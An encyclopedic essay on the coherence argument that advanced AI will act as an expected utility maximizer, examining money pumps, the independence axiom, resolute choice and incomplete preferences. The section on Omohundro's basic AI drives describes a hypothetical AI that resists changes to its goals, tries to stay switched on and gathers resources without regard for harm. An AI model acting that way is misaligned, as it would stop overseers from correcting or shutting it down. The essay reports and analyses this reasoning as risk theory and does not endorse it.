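# The argument that advanced AI will act as an expected utility maximizer

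## The argument and its premises

In writing on AI risk, the coherence argument uses the mathematics of choice to predict how future AI will behave. An AI with badly ordered preferences will sometimes pay for things it could have kept for free. Proponents argue that a capable AI will avoid such waste and will therefore behave approximately as if it were maximizing expected utility, which economists use to describe rational choice under uncertainty. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, gave the first well-known version of the argument in 2007 and 2008. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a more general one in 2017. Many readers also concluded that such an AI would pursue its goals single-mindedly and would be dangerous unless its designers took great care.

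Omohundro and Yudkowsky wanted to know what they could predict about an AI that nobody had built yet. Engineers might make it from neural networks, theorem provers or evolutionary algorithms, and it might later rewrite itself, so a forecast that depended on one design would be of little use. The two men therefore looked to decision theory for something that every capable system would have in common.

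### Preferences, lotteries and utility

In decision theory, an agent is anything that makes choices. It prefers one option to another if it ranks the first as more worth choosing, and it is indifferent if it ranks them equally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers treat a preference as a judgement that explains a choice, while many economists treat it as only a disposition to choose. Writers on AI tend to take the economists' view. In *Coherence theorems*, a page on Arbital, the online encyclopedia Yudkowsky wrote for, an agent prefers one pizza topping to another if it takes the first when offered a slice of each. This definition makes it possible to discuss a machine's preferences without first settling whether it has an inner life.

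A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and the expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is given a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, Bangkok's utility is the chance of Cardiff at which the traveller would be indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery between the other two cities. If that chance is 75 per cent, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75, the same as the expected utility of the lottery (0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 1). A lottery with only a 60 per cent chance of Cardiff has an expected utility of 0.6, so the traveller would do better to take Bangkok.

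The scale is arbitrary, as it is with temperature, so the numbers 1, 4 and 5 describe this traveller just as well as 0, 0.75 and 1. Utility measures how strongly the agent prefers some outcomes to others, not money or pleasure. An expected utility maximizer is an agent whose choices an observer can describe as always taking the option with the highest expected utility, whether or not the agent calculates anything.

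### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The traveller example takes for granted that an agent weighs lotteries by their expected utility. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences allow that description. They found four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
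- Transitivity: if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then it ranks A at least as high as C.
- Continuity: if the agent ranks B between A and C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, then it prefers a chance p of A and otherwise C to the same chance of B and otherwise C, whatever C is.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. This function is unique up to the choice of zero point and unit.

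The proof works like the holiday example. Completeness and transitivity order the outcomes from worst to best. By continuity, each outcome in between is exactly as good as some lottery between the worst and the best, and the chance of the best in that lottery serves as the outcome's utility. By independence, replacing each prize in a complicated lottery with its equivalent lottery leaves the agent's ranking unchanged. This reduces the complicated lottery to one between the worst and best outcomes, in which the chance of the best equals the original lottery's expected utility. For example, an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam reduces to a 3/8 chance of Cardiff. From here on, a coherent agent is one whose preferences satisfy the four axioms.

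The theorem shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms can be described as maximizing expected utility. It does not cover agents that violate an axiom, and it does not involve losses, trades or exploitation. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's forecast by Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, describes the theorem as a demonstration that others can exploit any agent that does not maximize expected utility. That is a separate claim and needs its own argument. It also does not follow from the later theorem of the statistician Leonard Savage, which covers agents that must form their own probabilities and uses an axiom called the sure-thing principle in place of independence.

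### A penny lost on pizza

The best-known argument of this separate kind is in Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), which he wrote for Arbital and later posted on the discussion site LessWrong. It describes a diner who prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. No numbers can represent these preferences, since onion would have to score higher than itself. The diner might accept this and decline to assign numbers to toppings.

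Suppose, though, that the diner is about to receive a slice of mushroom pizza and can have pineapple instead for one penny. The diner prefers pineapple and pays. Before the slice arrives, the cook offers to replace the pineapple with onion for free, and the diner accepts. The cook then offers to replace the onion with mushroom, also for free, and the diner accepts again. The diner will now get mushroom, as originally planned, but has one penny less.

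Decision theorists call this a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Here the alternative was to refuse every offer. The cook's three offers form a money pump, which is a series of offers, known in advance, through which an agent's own preferences lead it to pay for something it could have kept for free. The cook only needs to know what the diner prefers. For readers who doubt that many people would pay even a penny over toppings, Yudkowsky suggests substituting a stronger preference, such as not wanting one's house to burn down, and counting the loss in wasted time if money seems unimportant.

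Three toppings can be ranked without ties in six ways, and a diner with any of these rankings would keep the penny, so the example does not show which toppings the diner should prefer. It also concerns only transitivity, the axiom that circular preferences violate. Defending completeness, continuity and independence in the same way requires a money pump for each.

### Omohundro's self-improving machine

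The original theorems start from axioms that a rational agent is supposed to accept. Omohundro granted in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007) that one can hardly assume a machine with a complicated history will obey them, so the axioms alone are not enough to predict its behavior. He thought it much stronger to show that violating the axioms makes a system waste resources. He called anything that uses up a system's resources with no benefit by the system's own standards a vulnerability. The resources he had in mind were space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work), because nearly every goal requires them.

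The full derivation is in an appendix to Omohundro (2007), *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*. As Smith (2008) summarizes it in *Utility, social utility, democracy, and altruistic and moral behavior from unexploitability*, an agent with circular preferences loses money much as the diner did, and an agent that misprices lotteries loses money to a bookie. For example, an agent might value A at 10 dollars, B at nothing, and an even chance of either at 6 dollars instead of 5. The bookie sells the agent the lottery for 6 dollars, flips the coin, and buys back the prize at the agent's own price. The bookie loses 4 dollars if the prize is A and gains 6 if it is B, for an average gain of 1 dollar a round. This is weaker than the pizza case because the agent may well come out ahead in a single round, and its loss becomes nearly certain only over many rounds. Smith adds that the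 derivation presupposes something like money, and agents willing to spend it to reach states they like better.

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture from March 2008, Omohundro argued that evolution and markets remove irrational behaviour only in situations that actually arise. He gave the example of a bird that attacked its own reflection in a shiny car bumper for hours, every day for a month. Had its species evolved among such bumpers, males that ignored them would have left more offspring. Similarly, traders have an incentive to exploit a competitor's inconsistent bets, which pushes the competitor toward consistency, but only where somebody is currently exploiting them. A self-improving AI, one that understands its own workings and can change them, can search itself for weaknesses that no rival has found. It has an incentive to remove each one, provided the repair does not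 take too many resources. In Omohundro's view, the limit of this process is the rational agent of economics. Since some repairs may not meet that condition, his conclusion concerns the direction in which such systems move.

An agent can act like an expected utility maximizer without storing a utility function anywhere, so Omohundro gave further reasons to expect an explicit one. Designers may leave a system's first goals implicit in an algorithm. But a system that can foresee the effects of its actions will also foresee that its later versions will modify themselves, and those versions can serve its present goals only if it has made them clear. Conflicts between goals give the system another reason to make its goals explicit. A machine that plays both chess and checkers has to decide how much of one is worth how much of the other, and a utility function specifies that trade-off.

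Omohundro (2007) then turned, in *The Basic AI Drives*, to the behaviour that worried him. He used the word "drive" for a tendency that a system will have unless someone explicitly counteracts it. His recurring example was a robot built only to play chess. If anyone altered the robot's utility function, its later choices would be bad by its present standard, so it has reason to protect the function. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later page on Omohundro's site, says the robot would resist even a change that had it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. The robot can't play chess when it is off, so it will try to stay on, although no programmer gave it a wish to survive. More matter and energy allow more chess, so it will gather them, with no built-in concern for anyone it harms in the process.

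He allowed that an agent in a conflict might deliberately add to its utility function a desire for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and let its opponent know, because the threat would then be credible. He also described a drive toward creativity, which he thought might give rise to music and poetry. He feared that the other drives, left alone, would produce what looks to humans like an "obsessive paranoid sociopath". He thought this was avoidable, since designers choose the first utility function and can put human values into it.

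Armstrong and colleagues distinguish the weaker claim that an AI of no special design could develop these drives from the stronger claim that it very likely would. They find the evidence for the weaker claim strong, because each change makes the AI better at achieving its original goal, so nothing in its original programming prevents the change. They argue that the stronger claim depends on assumptions that Omohundro did not state.

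### Yudkowsky's many theorems

Yudkowsky's version does not require the AI to modify itself or store a utility function. To a sceptic who asks why an AI would care that expected utility is popular in textbooks, he replies that people who try to rule out self-defeating behaviour, in various senses, keep arriving at the same mathematical structure. Such results are called coherence theorems. Arbital defines them as theorems showing that an agent's beliefs or behaviour must be viewable as consistent in some way, or else the agent suffers some penalty.

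One of his examples is Robert, a hospital administrator who has a fixed budget and wants only to save as many lives as possible. If Robert spends a million dollars on a transplant that saves one child and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would have saved three people, he could have saved more lives with the same money. If no other way of spending the budget would save more lives, then, leaving aside complications with purchases too large for the remaining budget, his choices fit some consistent price per life, even though he doesn't value money in itself.

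A similar argument applies to probabilities. Suppose someone gives a coin a 60 per cent chance of landing heads and a 70 per cent chance of landing tails. This person is offered 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, in exchange for one apple now. The person values the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so they accept it and lose a fifth of an apple however the coin lands. Yudkowsky treats the Allais choices, a pair of gambles on which many people violate independence, in a similar way, and refers readers to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem for a rigorous result. He argues that far fewer theorems support rival theories of choice.

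The collection is more mixed than that suggests. Arbital distinguishes theorems that attach a penalty to inconsistency from theorems that only translate certain consistency properties into mathematical form. Its one-sentence statement of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, the best-known result on the list, includes no penalty, so that theorem belongs to the second group.

To get from the theorems to AI, Yudkowsky relies on whatever process made the AI powerful. If that process has removed all the self-defeating behaviour that humans can notice, the AI will probably look to humans as though it had consistent probabilities and a consistent utility function. He grants that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute, because a complicated problem has too many possibilities to consider. But he doubts that this helps a human forecaster much, because where a powerful AI goes in circles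 because the way out is too hard to compute, humans will not see the circle either. The claim also concerns only outward behaviour, so it allows that Robert may find it taboo to price a life and may never think of a figure. Yudkowsky calls the demonstrations with pizza and apples, which are not proofs, intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist.

Yudkowsky's reply about computing requirements leaves him with a more modest conclusion than Omohundro's. An AI could violate the axioms in ways no human can detect and still fit Yudkowsky's description.

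Omohundro and Yudkowsky largely agree about the danger. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* reports that Yudkowsky, like Omohundro, thinks a friendly AI is possible, but expects most AIs to be extremely dangerous simply because they are indifferent to something humans value. Matter and energy are as useful for making paperclips as for building a galaxy of happy beings.

### The argument in four steps

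Stripped of the differences between its two authors, the argument runs as follows:

1. Violating any one of the four axioms exposes an agent to sure loss.
2. Advanced AI will avoid such exposure.
3. So advanced AI will act as an expected utility maximizer.
4. Knowing this tells people something about how the AI will behave, including that it is likely to be dangerous.

Given the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. An agent that avoids every such exposure violates none of the axioms, so it ranks its options by expected utility. Step 4 needs other support, chiefly the reasoning about drives, because the theorem doesn't limit what an agent may want. Omohundro and Yudkowsky both put the argument a little less strictly, in terms of approximation, and an approximate version of steps 2 and 3 may be all a forecaster needs.

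Step 1 is easier to refute, because one way of violating an axiom that never leads to a sure loss would be enough. The pizza cycle supports step 1 only for transitivity.

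## Does violating independence lead to sure losses?

Critics of expected utility theory reject independence more often than any other axiom. Completeness, transitivity and continuity already allow an observer to give every lottery a score that matches the agent's ranking, but they leave open how the score depends on probabilities. Independence makes that dependence linear. For the traveller choosing between cities, moving ten percentage points from Amsterdam to Cardiff then adds 0.1 to expected utility, whether the chance of Cardiff rises from 40 to 50 per cent or from 90 to 100. Without independence, the traveller could care more about the last ten points because they make Cardiff certain. The traveller could still rank every lottery without going in circles, but the ranking might not match the expected value of any utility function. The pizza cook could not exploit this traveller, so the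 case for independence needs a different scheme.

### The sure-thing principle

Savage's theorem covers choices where the probabilities are not given. *The sure-thing principle* (Savage 1988, first published in 1954) describes a businessman who is considering buying a property and believes that the next presidential election affects its value. He would buy if he knew that the Republican was going to win, and also if he knew that the Democrat was. He therefore decides to buy without knowing who will win.

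Savage left this as an informal idea, because a formal version would have needed further axioms about knowledge, and he used it to motivate more exact conditions. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, report that nearly all decision theorists now give the name to one of these, Savage's second postulate. It concerns acts, where an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Take any event E and any acts f, g, h and h′. Write fEh for the act that has the same outcome as f if E happens and the same outcome as h if it does not. The postulate is:

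fEh ≽ gEh if and only if fEh′ ≽ gEh′

Here ≽ means that the agent ranks the first act at least as high as the second. Both acts on the left give h when E does not occur, and both acts on the right give h′. The postulate requires that replacing h with h′ in both acts not change their ranking. Baccelli and Hartmann prove that, for an agent with complete and transitive preferences, the postulate is equivalent to a form of the businessman's case-by-case reasoning.

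Independence has the same structure, with C as the shared part. But C has a stated probability, while the event E may have none until the agent assigns it one. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, discusses a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg where this difference matters. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet $100 on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Within each pair, both bets pay the same if the ball is yellow, so the sure-thing principle forbids this combination of preferences. These people aren't given the probability of black, so the puzzle is a problem for Savage's theory first.

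### Yudkowsky's switch and coin

The best-known violation of independence itself comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Yudkowsky uses a simplified version in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. Most people prefer a certain $1 million (1A) to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million (1B). Most also prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million (2B) to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million (2A). If u is the utility of each prize, these two preferences require:

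u(1M) > 0.9 u(5M) + 0.1 u(0)

0.5 u(1M) + 0.5 u(0) < 0.45 u(5M) + 0.55 u(0)

Subtracting 0.5 u(0) from both sides of the second line and doubling the result gives u(1M) < 0.9 u(5M) + 0.1 u(0), which contradicts the first. No utility function fits both preferences, however little the extra millions matter to the person. Each gamble in the second pair gives a one-half chance of playing the corresponding gamble in the first pair, and otherwise pays nothing. By independence, adding the same chance of nothing to both gambles should not affect the choice between them.

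Yudkowsky turns the contradiction into a game. A switch starts at A, and a host will flip a coin. The player gets nothing on heads. On tails, the player gets the certain million if the switch is at A, or the 90 per cent chance of $5 million if it is at B. Before the flip, the player faces the second pair of gambles, prefers 2B, and pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, the player faces the first pair, prefers 1A, and pays another penny to move the switch back.

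Yudkowsky describes only what happens if the coin lands tails, when the player gets the same million as by leaving the switch alone, minus two cents. If it lands heads, the player gets nothing either way but has still lost the first penny. The strategy therefore does worse than leaving the switch alone, however the coin lands.

### Three ways to play

A short-sighted agent, which judges each offer without considering the next, loses in this way. But an agent in a money pump knows the offers in advance, so it can do better by thinking ahead.

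A sophisticated chooser predicts its own later choices and plans around them. It foresees that after tails it would pay to move the switch back, so it declines to pay the first penny. It loses no money, but it ends up with a 50 per cent chance of $1 million when it would rather have had a 45 per cent chance of $5 million. Now suppose the host also offers to lock the switch at B for five cents. The sophisticated chooser accepts if it cares enough about the difference, because it knows it would move an unlocked switch back after tails. It could have had the same lottery for one cent by moving the switch and leaving it there, so it ends up four cents poorer than it needed to be, however the coin lands.

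A resolute chooser picks the best overall plan at the start and carries it out even when its later preferences favour another action. It pays one cent to move the switch to B. After tails, it turns down the offer to switch back, although it would take the certain million if that were the only choice it faced. It gets the lottery it wanted at the lowest available price, and no other plan dominates the one it followed.

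### Hammond's theorem and Gustafsson's money pump

The economist Peter Hammond identified assumptions that rule out resolute choice. His *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988) represents decisions as trees, with some branch points for the agent's choices and others for chance. Hammond assumes that the agent treats the part of the tree still ahead as a separate decision problem, regardless of how it got there. He also assumes that if two trees make the same consequences achievable, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both, even if the trees have different shapes. These assumptions apply to every finite tree.

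Suppose an agent prefers A to B and could face either of two decision trees. In the first, the agent gets to choose between A and B with probability p, and otherwise gets C. If it reaches the choice, C is no longer possible, so it takes A. In the second, the agent chooses at the start between "A with probability p, otherwise C" and "B with probability p, otherwise C". Both trees offer the same two lotteries, so the agent must end up with the same one in both, which is the lottery with A in it. This is the choice that the independence axiom requires. With continuity added, the agent must maximize expected utility.

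Decision analysts rely on the same connection when they solve a decision tree backward from its last choices, replacing each later choice with its value. *Rolling Back Decision Trees Requires the Independence Axiom!* reports that independence is necessary for this method.

People often summarize Hammond's result as "dynamic consistency plus consequentialism implies independence", where dynamic consistency means carrying out the plan made at the start and consequentialism means considering only what is still possible. Hammond himself used "consistency" for something closer to what the summary calls consequentialism. Losses do not appear in the theorem under either usage, so it does not by itself support step 1 of the coherence argument.

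Gustafsson has supplied the missing money pump, which works even on an agent that plans ahead. In terms of Yudkowsky's game, the switch now starts at B, and the host announces that after tails the player may move it to A for free. The host will withdraw that offer for a penny, paid before the flip. A sophisticated chooser expects that it would accept the free move and end up with 2A. It prefers 2B minus a penny, so it pays. But it could have kept 2B for free by refusing both offers, so it ends up a penny poorer whether the coin lands heads or tails.

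This pump covers agents that prefer A to B but reverse the preference once C is mixed in. The standard theorem also needs to exclude an agent that prefers A to B but is indifferent between the two mixtures. Gustafsson reduces that case to the first by making A slightly worse, but still preferred to B. The mixture containing the worsened A is then worse than the original mixture, and so worse than the mixture containing B, which gives the agent the reversed preferences that the pump exploits. This step uses completeness, transitivity and a dominance principle, so the full argument for independence is only as strong as the argument for completeness.

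### Can a rational agent care about the spread of outcomes?

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends Allais's pattern of choice as rational. Her risk-weighted expected utility theory starts with the utility of a lottery's worst outcome. It then adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. In ordinary expected utility theory the weight is the probability itself. A cautious agent might use the square of the probability, which gives less weight to improvements that are unlikely. A common dollar version of Allais's gambles shows the effect:

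| | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| Gamble 3 | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $5M | $0 |

Let the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 2. Gamble 1 scores 1 and Gamble 2 scores 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, so the agent chooses Gamble 1, the certain million. Gamble 3 scores 0.11² = 0.0121 and Gamble 4 scores 2 × 0.1² = 0.02, so it chooses Gamble 4, which has the bigger prize. These choices violate independence, but the agent ranks all lotteries by a single, stable rule. Buchak compares a person's possible futures with the members of a population. Someone who values equality need not rank societies by total welfare, and similarly an agent might care how good and bad outcomes are spread across its possible futures.

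An argument by Gustafsson applies directly to these preferences. Suppose that a coin flip determines whether the agent chooses between Gambles 1 and 2 or between Gambles 3 and 4, and that taking Gamble 1 or Gamble 4 costs a penny. An agent with Allais's preferences pays the penny in both cases. Before the coin lands, this gives it a 50 per cent chance of $1 million, a 5 per cent chance of $5 million and a 45 per cent chance of nothing. A plan to take Gamble 2 or Gamble 3 instead would have given it the same chances and saved the penny.

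Buchak cannot reply that caution justifies giving up the penny because, as Gustafsson notes, she accepts an even stronger dominance principle than the one his argument uses. She can still question his assumption that, at every point in the decision tree, a rational agent follows the plan whose prospects it prefers at that point, since a resolute chooser does not always do so.

### The case for resolute choice

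The philosopher Edward McClennen developed the theory of resolute choice in a 1990 book. In the chapter *Consequentialist constructions*, he argued that Hammond's principle closely parallels a set of four conditions. One is separability, the requirement to treat the rest of a decision tree as if it stood alone. McClennen gave up separability but kept the requirement to carry out one's plans.

An agent can violate independence without ever suffering a sure loss if it ranks complete plans, ranks every dominated plan below the plan that dominates it, and carries out the plan it ranks highest. It can use Buchak's formula to rank the plans. It will never carry out a dominated plan, because a plan it ranks higher is also available. So step 1 of the coherence argument, read as a claim about sure loss, is false for independence.

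Gustafsson replies that resolute choice is either irrational or gives up the preferences it was meant to protect. After tails, the resolute player could pay a penny to swap its gamble, which has a 10 per cent chance of paying nothing, for a certain million. It would prefer to swap, but it sticks to its plan. It adopted the plan to get a good lottery before the flip, and that lottery is over. If the player now changes its preferences to match the plan, it no longer has the preferences that the money pump was about, and having to change them to avoid exploitation counts against them. If it makes itself unable to deviate, it has used an option that the original game did not include. Gustafsson also considers it irrational to care about keeping to a plan for its own sake, since a past decision gives no reason to act once the original reasons for it have gone.

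These are serious objections to resolute choice as an ideal of rationality, but they do not show that a resolute agent loses money. That difference matters when forecasting AI behaviour, because a designer could build a machine that carries out its plans even if resolute choice is not ideally rational.

### The 2026 debate on LessWrong

*On The Independence Axiom*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, argued against independence and compared the axiom to the parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for centuries to prove before they found consistent geometries without it. The post originally described both sophisticated and resolute choosers as immune to money pumps. The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out in a comment that sophisticated choosers sometimes settle for a dominated plan, which is a money pump on the usual definition. A note later added to the post conceded this and said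 that only resolute choosers are immune.

Another commenter asked in what sense an agent that keeps the switch at B after tails prefers 1A, if preferences are whatever its choices reveal. Someone replied that the agent would choose 1A in a one-off decision between 1A and 1B. This is a good reply, because an observer could detect the violation of independence by offering the two pairs of gambles separately.

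The post also defends Allais's pattern directly, arguing that a person with a large safety net can bear more risk elsewhere, so the shared part of two gambles should affect the choice between them. A commenter objected that people show the opposite pattern. In the table above, they take less risk when the shared 89 per cent pays $1 million than when it pays nothing.

The post's main example is an agent that maximizes the long-run growth of its wealth, an idea taken from the ergodicity economics of Ole Peters and his collaborators. If a fair coin adds 50 per cent to a stake on heads and removes 40 per cent on tails, the average return is 5 per cent a round. But an agent that stakes everything every time loses 10 per cent over a typical pair of rounds, one heads and one tails, because 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. An agent that stakes a quarter of its wealth each time gains about 1.25 per cent over the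 same pair. On this theory, the right way to value a gamble depends on how wealth changes over time. The scale should be logarithmic when gains multiply and linear when they add up. The author concludes that an agent maximizing long-run growth violates independence and avoids exploitation by keeping to its overall strategy.

Several readers disputed that the growth-rate agent violates independence. One argued that it maximizes the expected logarithm of its final wealth, which makes it an expected utility maximizer. The author replied that the growth-rate agent differs from a logarithmic one when gains are additive, because only the growth-rate agent then becomes indifferent to risk. The reader answered that the difference nearly disappears for small bets, and that indifference to risk on large bets can ruin the agent and so reduce its growth. Another commenter noted that expected utility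 maximizers also keep to their plans. The post has no case in which reconsidering halfway would change the growth-rate agent's choice, so it does not show that the agent is resolute. This makes the example much weaker evidence against independence than Buchak's formula combined with resolute choice.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asked whether AIs that obey independence would come to control more resources in a market full of different agents. One answer was that this depends on how one measures success. In the coin game, betting everything gives the highest average wealth because a few players win enormous amounts, but betting a quarter of one's wealth does better in nearly every long series of bets.

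### Branches that did not happen

A second criticism comes from research on updateless decision theory. An updateless agent chooses a complete policy, a rule for what to do after every possible observation, and still cares about possible worlds that its observations later rule out. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who worked on the theory, argued in 2022 that every argument for utility he knew of assumes that agents stop caring about those worlds. In Yudkowsky's game, the player sees tails and then stops considering what would have happened on heads. Garrabrant thinks agents that are stable under reflection would not do this.

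A standard thought experiment shows that caring about a branch that can no longer happen can be profitable. A reliable predictor flips a coin. On tails it asks the agent for $50, and on heads it pays the agent $1 million, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. After tails, an agent that only looks forward refuses, because paying can no longer gain it anything. Before the flip, however, a policy of paying is worth far more than a policy of refusing, so an updateless agent pays. This is not a clean violation of independence, because the prize on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails and therefore differs between the two policies.

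One reply to *On The Independence Axiom* was that an updateless agent still obeys independence when it chooses a policy, but its utility function is over different things than an ordinary agent's. That is true of updateless decision theory as its proponents usually write it, which ranks policies by expected utility. But Wei Dai, who wrote up the theory in 2009, commented that it had come partly from asking what happens without independence, and that the original version used expected utility for mathematical uncertainty only as a placeholder. Garrabrant has pointed out that one could give an updateless agent a ranking of lotteries that violates independence and have it pick the policy whose lottery it ranks highest. Since the agent chooses only once, it has no later preference that conflicts with its first and that an exploiter could use.

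The dispute is therefore about whether a rational agent may let branches of the decision tree that it can no longer reach affect its choice. If it may not, Hammond's theorem and Gustafsson's money pump support independence; otherwise, an agent can violate independence and still avoid sure losses. One reason to ignore those branches is that an agent that considers them will sometimes pass up what it would now rather have. Resolute choice also requires the agent to fix its plan at some starting point, and it is unclear what that would be for an agent that keeps discovering possibilities its plan did not cover.

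Self-modification complicates Omohundro's and Yudkowsky's arguments. A sophisticated chooser will pay someone to lock the switch, and a machine that can rewrite itself could install the lock without paying anyone. Gustafsson would count this as an extra option, which an exploiter could make too expensive to use, but in a real machine the difficulty of installing the lock would depend on how the machine was built. Garrabrant doubts that systems produced by machine learning will be updateless by the time humans lose control of them. He thinks that systems able to inspect and modify themselves might quickly become updateless, for much the same reasons that others expect them to have a utility function.

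## Do completeness and continuity follow from avoiding losses?

Gustafsson's full argument for independence assumes completeness, and so do his arguments for transitivity and continuity. So neither the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem nor the most careful arguments for the other three axioms apply to an agent with incomplete preferences. In 2023 Thornley argued that writers on AI had missed this. They often wrote that "coherence theorems" prove the first step of the argument, that every agent risks following a dominated strategy unless it acts as an expected utility maximizer. Thornley checked the theorems they cited and concluded that none proves this.

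### What the theorems cover

The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage assume completeness and do not involve losses. Dutch book theorems are about sets of bets that guarantee a loss, like the apple bets on Yudkowsky's coin. They show that a bookie can construct such a set against an agent if and only if the agent's degrees of belief break the laws of probability. This restricts only the agent's beliefs, and its preferences could still have any structure. Cox's theorem shows that degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities, but it does not involve preferences or losses.

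Wald's complete class theorem comes closest, and Yudkowsky relies on it most. It concerns policies, meaning rules for choosing an action after each possible observation. In a simple case with nothing to observe, a doctor does not know which of two illnesses a patient has and can give one of three treatments. The numbers are utilities:

| | Illness 1 | Illness 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment X | 10 | 0 |
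| Treatment Y | 0 | 10 |
| Treatment Z | 4 | 4 |

A doctor who flips a coin between X and Y can expect 5 whichever illness the patient has, so choosing Z is a dominated strategy, even though neither X nor Y alone beats Z for both illnesses. Z is also never the best choice, whatever the probabilities of the two illnesses. If illness 1 has probability p, X has an expected utility of 10p and Y of 10(1 − p), and at least one of these is 5 or more. If Z scored 6 for both illnesses, nothing would dominate it, and it would be the best choice for a doctor who thought the illnesses equally likely. More generally, according to the theorem, a policy avoids domination if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities in which every possibility has a probability above zero.

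This is a strong result, because it derives the probabilities from the requirement to avoid waste. Thornley objects that every cell of the table already contains a single number. The proof starts from these numbers, and an agent can supply them only if its preferences over outcomes are complete and transitive. Treating the coin flip's even chance of 10 or 0 as worth 5 also assumes that the agent values known chances by their expected utility, so the theorem can't be used to defend independence either.

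Thornley found the same gap in Omohundro's 2007 derivation. Omohundro treated all noncircular preferences as a complete ranking, but an agent without circular preferences can still leave some pairs of options unranked.

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, replied that coherence theorems do exist, and he proved a small one. Suppose that for any two states of the world an agent has a price it would pay to move from the first to the second, and that it never loses money overall on a round trip. Then if it would pay to move from state 1 to state 2, and from 2 to 3, it will not move from 3 back to 1 unless someone pays it. Shah pointed out that this theorem assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every move. Thornley accepted the proof but noted that it rules out only cyclic preferences.

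Shah also found Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem odd, because it allows no assumption except the avoidance of dominated strategies. He argued that a plain-English summary of a theorem need not list every condition. He would have been more sympathetic to advice to mention completeness whenever people discuss these theorems. The two agreed on the mathematics, and Shah said he had already made the same criticism of the AI argument in different words.

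*Let's look for coherence theorems*, a post that followed this exchange, tested a precise version of the claim, which is that in a game of many turns, every strategy that does not maximize expected utility is dominated by another. A strategy counts as maximizing if it is best under some probabilities and some utility function that respects the player's ranking of outcomes, even if that ranking is incomplete. The claim still fails in a game where the player can refuse to play, or can name a whole number and win unless it matches a hidden one. Nothing dominates refusing, since any number might be the losing one. But whatever probabilities the player assigns, some numbers must be so unlikely to match that naming one of them has a higher expected utility than refusing.

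This counterexample needs infinitely many possibilities, so it is a bigger problem for the general theorem than for a forecast about real machines. The complete class theorem covers single-turn games, and the author did not know whether the claim holds for games with a fixed maximum number of turns.

### The egg and the album

Thornley argues that an agent can have incomplete preferences even if it always chooses something when it has to, because there are two ways to lack a preference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot if it contains an extra dollar. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. This second case is a preferential gap. No utility function can represent it, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg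 alone and the egg with a dollar, while the egg with a dollar must have more utility than the egg alone.

A simple rule can produce gaps. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent rates careers for love and for money but has no exact exchange rate between the two. It scores each career on two scales, one that weights love at 0.4 and money at 0.6 and another that reverses the weights, and it prefers one career to another only if that career scores higher on both. Accounting rates 0 for love and 10 for money, and music rates 10 for love and 0 for money. Accounting scores 6 to music's 4 on the first scale and 4 to music's 6 on the second, so the agent prefers neither. A small raise that lifts accounting's money rating to 11 increases its scores to 6.6 and 4.4, but music still scores higher on the second scale, so the gap remains.

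The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for agents with incomplete preferences. The agent starts with an egg and a dollar, and a trader offers an album for both. The agent has no preference between the two options, so it may accept. The trader then offers the egg alone for the album, and again the agent may accept. If it makes both trades, it has lost a dollar that it could have kept by refusing them.

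However, the agent's preferences don't force it to make either trade. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, it can trade A for B, but it will then refuse A-minus, because it gave up A and prefers A to A-minus. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, since it has none between A-minus and B, and its earlier choice only decides between them. The resolute player in Yudkowsky's switch game, by contrast, had to turn down a gamble it would otherwise have taken.

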